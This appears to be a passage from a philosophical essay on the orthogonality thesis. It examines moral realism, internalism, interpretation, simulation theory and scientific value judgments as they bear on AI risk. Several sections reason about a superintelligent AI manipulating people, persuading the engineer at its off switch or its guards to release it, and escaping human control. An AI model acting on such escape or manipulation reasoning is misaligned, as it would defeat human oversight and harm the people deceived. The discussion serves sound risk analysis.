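According to Häggström, intelligence would force an AI to give up an immoral goal only if three claims were all true:

- Realism: there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
- Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths.
- Internalism: any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He uses "cognitivism" to mean knowability, but philosophers more often use it for the view that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

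If any one of the claims is false, the AI can keep its goal. Suppose the Go player is considering whether to kill everyone. If it cannot discover the moral truths that would move it, it will keep planning as before. If it can discover them but internalism is false, it can agree that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, just as it disregarded the Ten Commandments. If there are no moral truths, it has nothing to discover. A false moral belief might still move it, but different AIs could make different mistakes.

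Even all three claims together might not be enough, because an agent that can learn moral truths may never do so. By the usual reasoning about goal preservation, a paperclip maximiser that expected studying ethics to change its goal would have a reason to avoid it. It could still learn what people believe about right and wrong without asking whether those beliefs are correct.

Häggström's version of internalism is also stronger than many that philosophers defend, because on his version moral knowledge must lead an agent to act. On many internalist views, as Dung notes, other motives can outweigh the moral one. Someone can sincerely believe that she ought to give more money away, feel a slight pull to do so, and still buy a new car. An AI with a slight concern for morality and a strong desire for paperclips might likewise keep making paperclips. A belief could thus motivate an agent a little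 without changing what it does, which helps explain how Bostrom can say, in a note that Müller and Cannon quote, that the orthogonality thesis does not presuppose Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate.

Häggström remarks on how benign the universe would be if the Tall Order were true, since the laws of nature would then guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked to make things better. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, a blog post on Bostrom's book, Häggström (2014) guessed that there is probably no such guarantee, but did not find the idea implausible enough to rule out. He added that nobody has proved either the orthogonality thesis or the claim that advanced AI would preserve its goals.

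### What internalism predicts

Dung grants, for the sake of argument, a strong form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Combined with realism and knowability, this seems to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about the concept of a moral judgment. It is a condition on when we may describe someone as making one, and does not predict what moral reasoning will cause an agent to do.

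Internalism implies that nobody counts as sincerely judging an act to be wrong unless she has some motive to avoid it. It does not follow that a clever system will have that motive. Similarly, every chess champion has by definition won a championship, but it does not follow that a strong player will win one.

Philosophers test internalism with the amoralist, who understands morality but is completely unmoved by it. An example is a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers on honesty, gives her students wise advice, and lies to them without discomfort whenever it is convenient. Opponents of internalism say that she judges lying to be wrong but does not care. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is sincerely making moral judgments.

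They have several ways to explain what she is doing instead. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the professor says that lying is "wrong", she may mean only that it is the sort of thing other people call wrong. Or she may lack real competence with moral words, perhaps as someone blind from birth might say many accurate things about colours without fully grasping what colour words mean. Neither explanation implies that she is unintelligent.

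Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for this case and implies only that the AI was insincere or did not fully mean what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Müller and Cannon could respond that an AI unable to make sincere moral judgments lacks something people have, and so falls short of general intelligence. That classification may be right, but an AI that used moral words only in inverted commas could still predict what people would condemn and write persuasive essays on ethics. It is hard to see which of its plans would work less well. To show that it would be a weak opponent, they would have to identify some other ability that an AI without sincere moral judgment would also lack.

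Dung's reply works less well against views that link morality and motivation through the nature of minds rather than the meaning of words. Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that more rational beings have better moral insight and are better motivated to act on it. If this view is true, it would predict how a superintelligence behaves. But it would need its own argument, including a reason to think that a being skilled at planning and prediction would also be rational in Kant's sense.

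Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI need not be psychologically normal. Müller and Cannon disagree with their critics in large part about whether an agent that only ever serves a fixed goal is practically rational, so this version of internalism cannot settle their dispute.

The philosopher Peter Railton hypothesizes that learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, developers might be unable to remove an AI's moral responses without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung discusses this hypothesis and replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation, but this reply is too quick if responding to a feature includes letting it guide what one does. Railton's hypothesis is about what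 usually happens when minds develop, so it needs evidence from actual minds, and it would not show that an amoral superintelligence is impossible.

### What philosophers believe

In 2020, the research database PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers on a hundred questions. Dung reports that among metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, 65.35 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 11.40 percent gave other answers. On moral motivation, 41.18 percent favoured internalism, 44.80 percent favoured externalism (the denial of internalism), and 16.74 percent gave other answers. The totals exceed 100 percent because respondents could endorse more than one view.

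Philosophers as a whole were also split. In PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41.01 percent of 1,429 respondents favoured internalism and 39.33 percent externalism. Nearly 12 percent were undecided, and about 6 percent thought the question too unclear to answer.

Dung calls the premises reasonably popular, but the argument for a moral superintelligence needs realism and internalism together. Based on the separate figures for each view, the share of metaethicists who accept both could be between about 7 and 41 percent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 27 percent. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27 percent. Many of the internalists presumably hold one of the weaker versions of internalism. The survey did not ask whether moral truths, if there are any, can be known, but Dung says that few philosophers in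 current debates doubt that they can.

Such a survey can show that a question is open among the people who have thought about it most. It would be unreasonable to dismiss internalism as a fringe view, or to rely on it to keep people safe. But the percentages don't measure how likely the views are to be true. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and opinion in a field can change without a new discovery. In a comparable group of departments, support for internalism fell from 34.9 percent in 2009 to 29.6 percent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 percent. But among philosophers who answered both surveys, support for both views fell slightly, by the same amount, so the change seems to have come mostly from different people answering.

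Häggström himself assigns the Tall Order some probability between zero and one. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If she gives the Tall Order a one in four chance of being true, her overall estimate falls to 15 percent. Häggström is unsure how best to assign probabilities to such philosophical claims, but he argues that uncertainty about this one can lower the estimated risk but not remove it. This is correct, though it gives little indication of how large the remaining risk is.

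### Two ways to repair the argument for risk

Müller and Cannon considered two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument they criticise. One is relativism about goals, the view that every goal is as good as any other. If this is true, there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals, and people who believe they are doing so are mistaken. Even a being with general intelligence could not reflect on its goals, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for general intelligence too, and both premises of the argument could use the same notion of intelligence.

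Müller and Cannon doubt this relativist repair because it would weaken the warning about AI. A relativist could say that human extinction is a risk according to her own ethics, but she would have to add that it might be good according to someone else's, and that no discussion could show which of them was right. Müller and Cannon would expect anyone relying on relativism to state and defend it, and they find that nobody has.

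Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral claims express attitudes and is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. Häggström's complaint is fair, because two people who care about suffering can check each other's facts and point out inconsistencies whether or not realism is true. The argument for risk does not depend on relativism, since a realist who is also an externalist can still fear a paperclip maximiser.

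Müller and Cannon's description does fit a paperclip maximiser. Arguments about ethics usually appeal to concerns that both sides share, and a paperclip maximiser might share none of ours, so discussing ethics with it could well be useless. That is a reason to worry about the maximiser and doesn't count against the warning.

The other assumption is that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. It would see that it should pursue different goals but keep pursuing the ones it had. Müller and Cannon compare this to weakness of will, but a weak-willed person usually wants to do better and feels a conflict that this AI would not. They ask whether insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation, and whether one that did would threaten humanity.

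The question about moral insight is the only serious difficulty, and Dung's account of the amoralist answers much of it. An AI with no motivation would presumably do nothing, but an AI can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

Müller and Cannon add that the argument for risk no longer needs the orthogonality thesis if we repair it by assuming that an AI can know what is right and not care. On Dung's reading, however, the thesis already allows for this. The argument still needs a claim about which goals an AI could have, because an AI without moral motivation might happen to want something harmless.

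### Moral truth and human survival

Even if moral knowledge did change an AI's goal, people would be safe only if morality favoured their survival. Müller and Cannon think that some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best. They do not advocate this view, but they think a superintelligence might come to accept it. They say that those who warn about AI do not take the position that extinction would be best, though sad for a human to contemplate. Häggström replies that Bostrom comes very close to that position in *Superintelligence*.

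Bostrom supposes that an action is right only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this rule might convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Since running human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, we would probably all die.

Bostrom would prefer a compromise in which the AI leaves the Milky Way to humans and other animals and converts everything else to produce pleasure. The AI would still have a hundred billion galaxies to convert, so it would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible good. He considers this preference consistent with placing great weight on morality.

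Häggström disagrees. He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to whether the compromise is right, because it changes only what happens in the Milky Way. He supposes that the Milky Way could hold either 10^24 thriving beings with the preserve or 10^45 even happier ones without it. By the utilitarian standard, choosing the preserve would then be far worse than any crime in history, and pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Häggström admits he still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

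Häggström also describes a bleaker case, in which the same moral theory is true but every sentient being experiences more suffering than enjoyment. The best achievable balance of enjoyment over suffering would then be zero, and the AI would try to exterminate all sentient life. Most people say they are happy, but he thinks evolution might have given us false beliefs about how happy we are.

Both cases depend on a disputed theory. Only about 13 percent of the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question on well-being favoured hedonism or a similar view. If people have a right not to be killed, it would be wrong to convert them into anything else. Dung says that if human extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. But an AI that replaced us for good moral reasons would still have overpowered humanity, so being able to evaluate ends does not by itself keep an AI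 under human control.

Bostrom raises the hedonium case while discussing a proposal to give an AI the goal of working out what is morally right and doing it. The proposal requires moral truths that the AI can discover, but not internalism, because the designers would supply the motive. The AI's final goal would be fixed and moral inquiry would be a means to it, so the AI could change its mind about what is right without questioning whether to do what is right. Häggström suggests also telling the AI to shut down, or do something else harmless, if it concludes that there is no objective morality.

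## Whether understanding people requires sharing their values

An AI that wanted to deceive people, or to set them against each other, would have to understand what matters to them. Müller and Cannon raise this as a worry about superintelligent instrumental agents. It seems to them that such an agent would need to understand the world, including other agents, their intentions and their ethical reflection on goals. They connect the worry with the "singularity paradox", the idea of a machine that is superintelligent and yet, in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's words, "too dumb to possess common sense".

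An AI could understand people without sharing their values if it could study those values entirely from outside, as a biologist studies what attracts moths. Several philosophers have argued that values can't be understood this way. If they are right, and if understanding a value from inside means holding it, then an AI skilled at manipulating people would share some of our values and might have to weigh them against its own goal.

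Suppose a fraudster who feels no loyalty to anyone plans to cheat Ruth, a retired nurse who prizes loyalty. He will write to her as Carol, who worked beside her for thirty years, and ask for a loan that Ruth must keep secret. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's observation that an intelligent social species might show loyalty to its group, but that an artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake.

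The fraudster might predict whether Ruth will pay, judge what she would call disloyal in a situation new to both of them, or imagine the request from her point of view. He might also endorse loyalty, which means thinking it worth having.

### Finding other people largely right

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand speakers of an unknown language. A visitor might hear people use the same strange word whenever it rains. The word may mean "rain", but it could mean "snow" if the speakers wrongly believe it is snowing. The visitor needs to know what the speakers believe to work out what their words mean, and vice versa.

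*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that Davidson gets out of the circle by holding one factor steady while studying the other. The visitor assumes that most of the speakers' beliefs are true, as the visitor sees it, and works out the meanings from there. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He regarded it as part of what interpreting someone is, so an interpreter cannot choose to do without it.

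Desires raise the same problem. A woman who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe umbrellas keep rain off. Or she may want to get wet and believe umbrellas attract water. Her behaviour fits both explanations, and we choose the first because we assume she wants roughly what we would want. According to *Finding Value in Davidson* (Myers 2020), Davidson held that a theory of interpretation must work out people's desires together with their beliefs and meanings, and that it needs a similar principle of charity to do so. *Language and the Objectivity of Value* argues for a strong version of this idea, that all thinking creatures share certain basic values, including some ethical ones.

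A Go program that applied charity to desires in the simplest way would assume that Ruth wants it to win at Go, and its predictions would soon fail. The program's subgoals might still let it start interpreting people, even though a follower of Davidson could conclude that it would never understand them. These subgoals include accurate information, working equipment and partners who keep their promises, and people want much the same, though often for other reasons. The program could then learn about loyalty by watching what Ruth does when loyalty requires her to give something up.

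Perhaps the overlap has to include final goals, but even this would give people little protection. Two sisters who both want their mother's house understand each other very well, and they quarrel because they want the same thing. Charity also requires only broad agreement, which leaves room for a disastrous difference. The fraudster and Ruth may agree about the value of health, comfort and money and disagree only about whether he should have her money.

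*Language and the Objectivity of Value* adapts the philosopher Tyler Burge's argument that rational creatures have a concept of agency, which lets them exercise responsibility over some of their attitudes, to show that the shared values include ethical ones. This comes closer to saying that a thinker must be able to evaluate its ends, but it requires responsibility only for some attitudes. The factory program arguably met that requirement when it abandoned its new plant because the evidence had changed, yet it never reconsidered its final goal. Engel also argues, in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, that Davidson's reasoning falls short of genuine moral realism, so it would not establish the first claim in Häggström's Tall Order.

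### Applying value words to new cases

Words such as "cruel", "rude" and "courageous" describe and evaluate at once. A cruel act is bad in some way, but not every bad act is cruel. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick concepts, and call more general ones, such as good and wrong, thin. In 1981 John McDowell used such words to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments mainly express attitudes such as approval and do not state beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

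1. Suppose we could split "cruel" into a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, plus a negative attitude towards them. Then someone could learn which acts are cruel without understanding what people hold against cruelty.
2. Nobody could learn this without that understanding.
3. So we cannot split "cruel" in this way.

Learning which acts a community calls cruel means being able to apply the word correctly to new cases and to notice one's own mistakes. McDowell argues from the case of a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider to its way of seeing things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot adopt, even in imagination, the sexual morality behind the word "lewd". He could memorise everything the community has called lewd so far, but he would have to guess whether a new style of dancing was lewd.

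Many philosophers explain this by saying that value concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things they apply to have nothing in common that one could grasp in neutral terms. Mocking a stammer and leaving a dog tied up without water are both cruel, but it is hard to say what unites them without relying on the idea of cruelty. Disloyalty is similar. If Ruth phoned Carol's daughter to check the story, she might be betraying a confidence or acting as a good friend. A fraudster who had only a list of acts Ruth once called disloyal would not know which of these Ruth would consider it to be.

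Value concepts are probably not completely shapeless. Children learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree with adults about new ones, so something must guide them, even if nobody can state it. There could also be a neutral pattern that is not part of the word's meaning, just as water is H2O although that is not part of what "water" means. An outsider who found the pattern could use the word well without understanding the concern behind it. *Disentangling the thick concept argument* (2007) raises a different objection, that the argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept.

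The fraudster can leave these disputes open, because even if McDowell is right, his second step requires only understanding what people see in the concept, not agreeing with them. An atheist may think that nothing is blasphemous and still know which new cartoon her devout neighbour will find blasphemous.

Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, described an observer who can follow how a community uses its value words, and anticipate what its members will say next, without sharing their values. The observer does have to enter imaginatively into the community's outlook and grasp the point of the words. McDowell's argument supports no stronger requirement. A manipulator needs the same skill, and having it doesn't prevent him from using it against the people he has learned to understand.

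Thick concepts even make the fraudster's task easier. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* notes that to accuse someone of infidelity is partly to evaluate what happened, but that the accusation fails if that person broke no agreement. Such judgments depend on facts, which the fraudster can invent. He can exploit what Ruth already thinks loyalty demands just by making her believe that Carol is desperate and has nobody else to ask.

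Williams also imagined a "hypertraditional" society, whose members use thick concepts, hardly ever reflect on their way of life, and have no thin concepts with which to ask whether it is good. Unlike observers, they hold the values their words express. But if such a society is possible, people can use value words expertly without being able to question their ends. Some philosophers would say it is impossible, because nobody can grasp "cruel" without grasping "bad". Even so, someone who can call an act bad may still be unable to ask whether their own final goal is worth pursuing.

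### Putting oneself in another person's place

A chess player can try to predict her opponent's next move by imagining herself on the other side of the board and deciding what she would do there. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal turned this idea into an account of how we understand other people, and Alvin Goldman became one of its most influential defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), we adopt the other person's beliefs and goals in imagination, feed them into our own decision-making, and attribute the resulting decision to her. Because we use our own minds as the model, we don't need general knowledge about how people think and behave.

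If the fraudster has never felt loyal to anyone, his mind may be a poor model of Ruth's.

The main rival account, the theory-theory, holds that we understand others by applying a largely unconscious theory of how minds work. One of its principles might be that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will do it. Ruth wants to stand by Carol and believes that a loan will help, so she will probably lend the money. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two approaches to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it. The calculation doesn't require anything that resembles a plane, and on the theory-theory a manipulator likewise needs only to know about loyalty.

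"Other things being equal" covers many exceptions, however, and simulation theorists can argue that we recognise them by imagining the situation, since no list of rules would include them all. Gordon makes the stronger claim that someone unable to simulate others could not represent them as having minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this would matter for prediction, since one might predict people's behaviour from a theory of their internal states without thinking of them as subjects. Someone who predicted Ruth's behaviour this way could still take her money.

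Daniel Dennett raised an early objection to simulation that helps show what it implies for AI. He pointed out that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines will depend on his knowledge of physics. He saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different, and concluded that simulation needs a theory. Heal and Goldman replied that it needs one only when the simulator is very different from what it simulates. People are alike enough to use their own minds as models of each other.

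By the same reasoning, an AI with a mind very unlike ours would have to understand us through a theory. This would make it a weak manipulator only if no theory of people could be good enough, which Heal and Goldman's reply does not show. An AI with a mind more like ours could simulate us, perhaps without sharing our goals. Heal has suggested that simulation works for rational steps, such as deciding to phone a restaurant because one wants sushi and believes the restaurant sells it, but that predicting the effects of a drug requires a theory. Any planner already has some way to get from goals and beliefs to actions. To predict what Ruth will do, the AI could calculate expected utility with her probabilities and utilities, then use its own utility function to decide what to do about her. Because people often don't maximise expected utility, the AI would need some theory to correct its prediction.

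Simulating someone's values also doesn't make a person act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who wants a beer, decides to enter a café, and goes in. Someone who imagines being Frank reaches the same decision "off-line" but doesn't go in. This is a kind of empathy, but it doesn't imply sympathy or goodwill.

Keeping one's own preferences out of a simulation takes effort, so the theory predicts egocentric errors. A fraudster who would never lend money to a friend may underestimate how readily Ruth will. He might lose a victim through that error, but it would not make him loyal.

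Emotions may be harder to simulate without being affected by them. In 2003, Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded to both. If seeing someone suffer similarly produces something like suffering in the observer, understanding that person's pain might motivate the observer to relieve it, or only to look away. Researchers also disagree about whether such mirroring helps us understand others or results from having understood them. Clinical studies of people with reduced emotional responses are better evidence on whether manipulation requires those responses.

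### What the fraud needs

Suppose the fraudster is choosing between two stories. If he offers Ruth a fake investment, he expects a 2 percent chance of getting $40,000, worth $800 on average. If he pretends to be Carol, he expects a 15 percent chance of getting $10,000, worth $1,500 on average, so he chooses the second story. Ruth's loyalty affects this calculation only by raising the probability that she will pay. If he also valued loyalty for its own sake, he would have to subtract something for abusing hers, and might decide to leave her alone.

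A crude version of the fraud only requires predicting people's choices, and a statistical pattern might be enough for that. For example, people who still write to former colleagues every Christmas might be more likely to lend them money. The fraudster could use this pattern without knowing why it holds.

The fraudster will need more if Ruth does something unexpected. She might reply that she wants to tell Carol's daughter, who is also an old friend. Ruth is loyal to both women, so she now has a reason to keep Carol's secret and a reason to reveal it. The fraudster has to judge which loyalty she will put first, and what "Carol" could say to change her mind. To do that, he must apply Ruth's idea of loyalty to a new case. He can do this without endorsing loyalty himself, by imagining her point of view or perhaps by drawing on long experience of similar people.

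Someone who does value loyalty might still understand Ruth better by noticing distinctions that the fraudster misses. Ordinary fraudsters can succeed despite this disadvantage because they can choose victims they find easy to read and drop those who become suspicious. An AI trying to escape human control might have to win over one particular person, such as the engineer in charge of its off switch, and a clumsy attempt could alert her. Even a small gap in understanding might then matter. The philosophical arguments don't indicate how large the gap would be, and experiments on AI persuasion are a better guide.

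### Predicting someone who questions her goals

After a third request for money, Ruth might begin to wonder whether Carol deserves her loyalty, or whether loyalty is as important as she has always thought. A fraudster who did not anticipate this would lose her as a victim. To anticipate it, he has to represent her asking whether one of her ends is worth pursuing, including what would sway her and what she would do afterwards. If he does this by simulating her, he goes through something like her inquiry himself.

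Müller and Cannon could argue that an AI able to conduct this inquiry on Ruth's behalf has everything it needs to do the same for itself. This is partly right, but questioning a goal requires another standard to test it against. Ruth tests her loyalty against her savings, her marriage and her sense of fairness, and an AI that simulates her borrows those concerns. If the AI's own goal were to win at Go, it could work out that Ruth would find that goal absurd, but this would give it no reason to question the goal unless it already shared some of her concerns.

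Davidson, McDowell and the simulation theorists give good reasons to think that a skilled manipulator must understand in detail what people care about, how they would extend their values to new cases, and how they might come to doubt those values. But their arguments do not show that the manipulator must evaluate its own ends.

An AI might still pick up values from the people it simulates. On some versions of simulation theory, we imagine other people's decisions by reusing the mechanism that makes our own, so we have to keep the imagined goals separate from our real ones. If developers trained a single system both to imitate people and to choose its own actions, it might not fully separate the simulated goals from its own, and a concern it was only modeling could begin to influence what it did. That concern could as easily be the fraudster's greed as Ruth's loyalty, because an AI that understood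 people well could simulate both.

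## Whether science requires judgments of value

An AI that could persuade its guards to release it might still need better weapons or machines than people have, and in some of Bostrom's scenarios it invents them. If original research required evaluating ends, a purely instrumental AI would have to rely on existing technology or get people to make discoveries for it.

Philosophers have found value judgments in several parts of science. Scientists have to decide when the evidence for a hypothesis is good enough, which of two rival theories to prefer, and which problems to work on. An AI doing science would have to make the same decisions, but it might be able to make all of them by asking what serves its final goal.

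### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to make value judgments because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists must decide whether it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had needed to be that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

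Decision theory makes the point precise. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Accepting it costs C₁ if it is false, and rejecting it costs C₂ if it is true. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × C₁, and the expected cost of rejecting is p × C₂. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If accepting a false hypothesis is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, the scientist should accept the hypothesis only if its probability is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above 0.5 is enough.

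Rudner had ethical losses in mind, but the formula works with losses of any kind. Suppose the program that runs a factory must decide whether to accept the hypothesis that a cheaper lubricant will not damage the machines. Damage would reduce output by 90 units, and doing without a safe lubricant would reduce it by 10, so the program should accept the hypothesis only if its probability is above 0.9. If the program could first try the lubricant on one old machine, where damage would reduce output by only 10 units, a probability above 0.5 would be enough. The program's final goal determines all these losses. The program would also use a lubricant that poisoned the workers if their absence reduced output by less than the lubricant increased it. Rudner's argument shows that a scientist who accepts hypotheses must have something at stake, but not necessarily anything moral.

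In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor might give the vaccine to children, and a vet might give it to pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would be wrong for one of the two uses. Applying the strictest standard to every use would not help, because it would be too strict for the monkeys. A law of nature bears on so many decisions that nobody could estimate the harm of mistakenly accepting it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to decide what to do.

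Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and needs a standard of evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it does not resemble science as we know it, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities. *Giving Up Certainties* raises a computational problem, which it credits to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. With n basic sentences, there are 2^n combinations of true and false to assign probabilities to. For 100 sentences that is about 10^30, although one could assign many of the probabilities at once.

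The philosopher John Norton also rejects Rudner's conclusion. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021), he argues that Rudner used "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a scientist only works out what the evidence supports. Ethical questions arise when she uses the result in a way that affects other people, such as approving a procedure for making a drug. When Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, he could hardly have adjusted his standard of evidence to allow for nuclear weapons. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

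An AI that acted on its own research would be both the scientist and the user of the results, so it would not matter much which role included the value judgments. It could follow Jeffrey's advice internally, with one part of the program estimating probabilities and another rating how good or bad each outcome would be. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, works like this. A real AI would not have the computing power to keep track of every possibility, so it would have to treat some well-supported claims as settled. It would then need thresholds like Rudner's, which it could set according to its final goal.

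### Choosing between theories

Scientists often have to choose between theories that explain much the same evidence. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn listed five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. But scientists can disagree about how to apply each criterion, and the criteria can conflict.

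When Copernicus proposed that the earth moves around the sun, his system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's older one, which put the earth at the centre. His became more accurate only after Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which used a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of the planet's motion. Calculating a planet's exact position took about as much work in either system.

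Even accuracy alone can favor different theories on different facts. The theory that burning uses up oxygen explained how the weights of substances change in chemical reactions. The older theory, that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, offered almost no explanation of these changes, but it could explain why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory could not. Chemists had to decide where accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn thought they could disagree without breaking any rule of science. In a passage that Norton quotes, he said that the criteria work as values that influence a choice rather than rules that determine it.

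*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more radical argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha. He applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that no method meeting certain reasonable conditions can always combine different criteria's rankings of theories into one ranking. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote yields no winner.

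The problem is much less serious if an agent can measure how much better one theory is than another. One method is to count the bits needed to write a theory down, then add the bits needed to record where its predictions go wrong. Suppose one theory takes 100 bits and its errors take 60, while a rival takes 120 bits and its errors take 20. The totals are 160 and 140, so the rival scores better although it is more complex. If every extra bit halves a theory's weight, the rival gets 2^20 (about a million) times as much weight. AIXI trades simplicity against accuracy in roughly this way. But the number of bits depends on the language used to write the theories, and no program can always find the shortest description of the data.

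Norton would doubt that any such formula works everywhere, because he thinks there are no universal rules for reasoning from evidence. Simplicity, he thinks, is a good guide only where facts about the subject make it one. But he strongly objects to calling Kuhn's criteria values. He argues that people pursue values for their own sake and can choose different ones, whereas scientists use these criteria to get closer to the truth. Which criteria succeed depends on what the world is like. Consistency is the easiest example, since at least one claim in an inconsistent theory must be false. Sankey's *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* likewise treats the norms of scientific method as reliable means to truth, but accepts that scientists still need judgment to weigh them.

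If the criteria are means to good prediction, an AI could learn how to weigh them by checking which weightings have predicted well in a given field. This would take a great many evaluative judgments, but the standard for all of them would be prediction, which the AI would value because it helped achieve its final goal. The AI also would not have to choose between theories whenever they conflicted. It could use each theory where it had predicted well and run experiments where they disagreed, as long as it could tell which experiments were worth running.

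### Choosing which problems to work on

Rudner mentioned an older argument that scientists must make value judgments to choose their problems. The usual reply was that this choice comes before science and is not part of its method. Even if that reply is right, an AI that could solve problems but not find good ones would depend on people to tell it what to investigate.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that the value of a scientific contribution depends partly on how interesting its subject is in itself. *The Republic of Science* (1962) says that living things are more interesting than the lifeless matter physicists study, but that physics makes up for this with its accuracy and broad theories. Polanyi also thought that a good scientist senses that a problem is promising before she can say why. A factory program would have no use for intrinsic interest, but it might acquire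 something like a scientist's hunches from experience, much as AlphaZero learned which positions were promising. But major discoveries are much rarer than games of Go, so the program would have less experience to learn from.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what makes some truths significant, when there are endlessly many and most are not worth knowing. He argued that significance depends on people's practical needs and curiosity, and that it passes from one question to another. If people want to cure a disease, the shape of a protein may matter because it bears on the cure, and a technique for imaging proteins may matter because it reveals the shape. Subgoals get their value in the same way in Bellman's equation, and an AI could rank problems like this with its final goal in place of human concerns. Kitcher did want people to revise their preferences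 through informed discussion before deciding what to research, but he proposed this as an ideal for science in a democracy and did not claim that discoveries are impossible without it.

An AI could compare problems by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it acts. Suppose the factory program can choose between two manufacturing methods. The first always yields 100 units. The second yields 160 units if a chemical is stable, which has a probability of 0.4, and 40 units if it is not. The second method's expected yield is 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 40 = 88 units, so without further research the program would choose the first. If an experiment could first show whether the chemical is stable, the program would use the second method only when it is, and its expected output would be 0.4 × 160 + 0.6 × 100 = 124 units. The experiment is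 therefore worth 24 units, and the program should run it if doing so would reduce output by less than that. An experiment that could not change any of the program's decisions would be worth nothing.

This works well when the program can identify possible uses for the answer. But some of the most useful research answered questions whose uses nobody could foresee. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the physicist David Deutsch gives the example of someone in 1900 asking how to generate enough electricity for the year 2000. The properties of the uranium atom turned out to be part of the answer, but nobody in 1900 would have said so.

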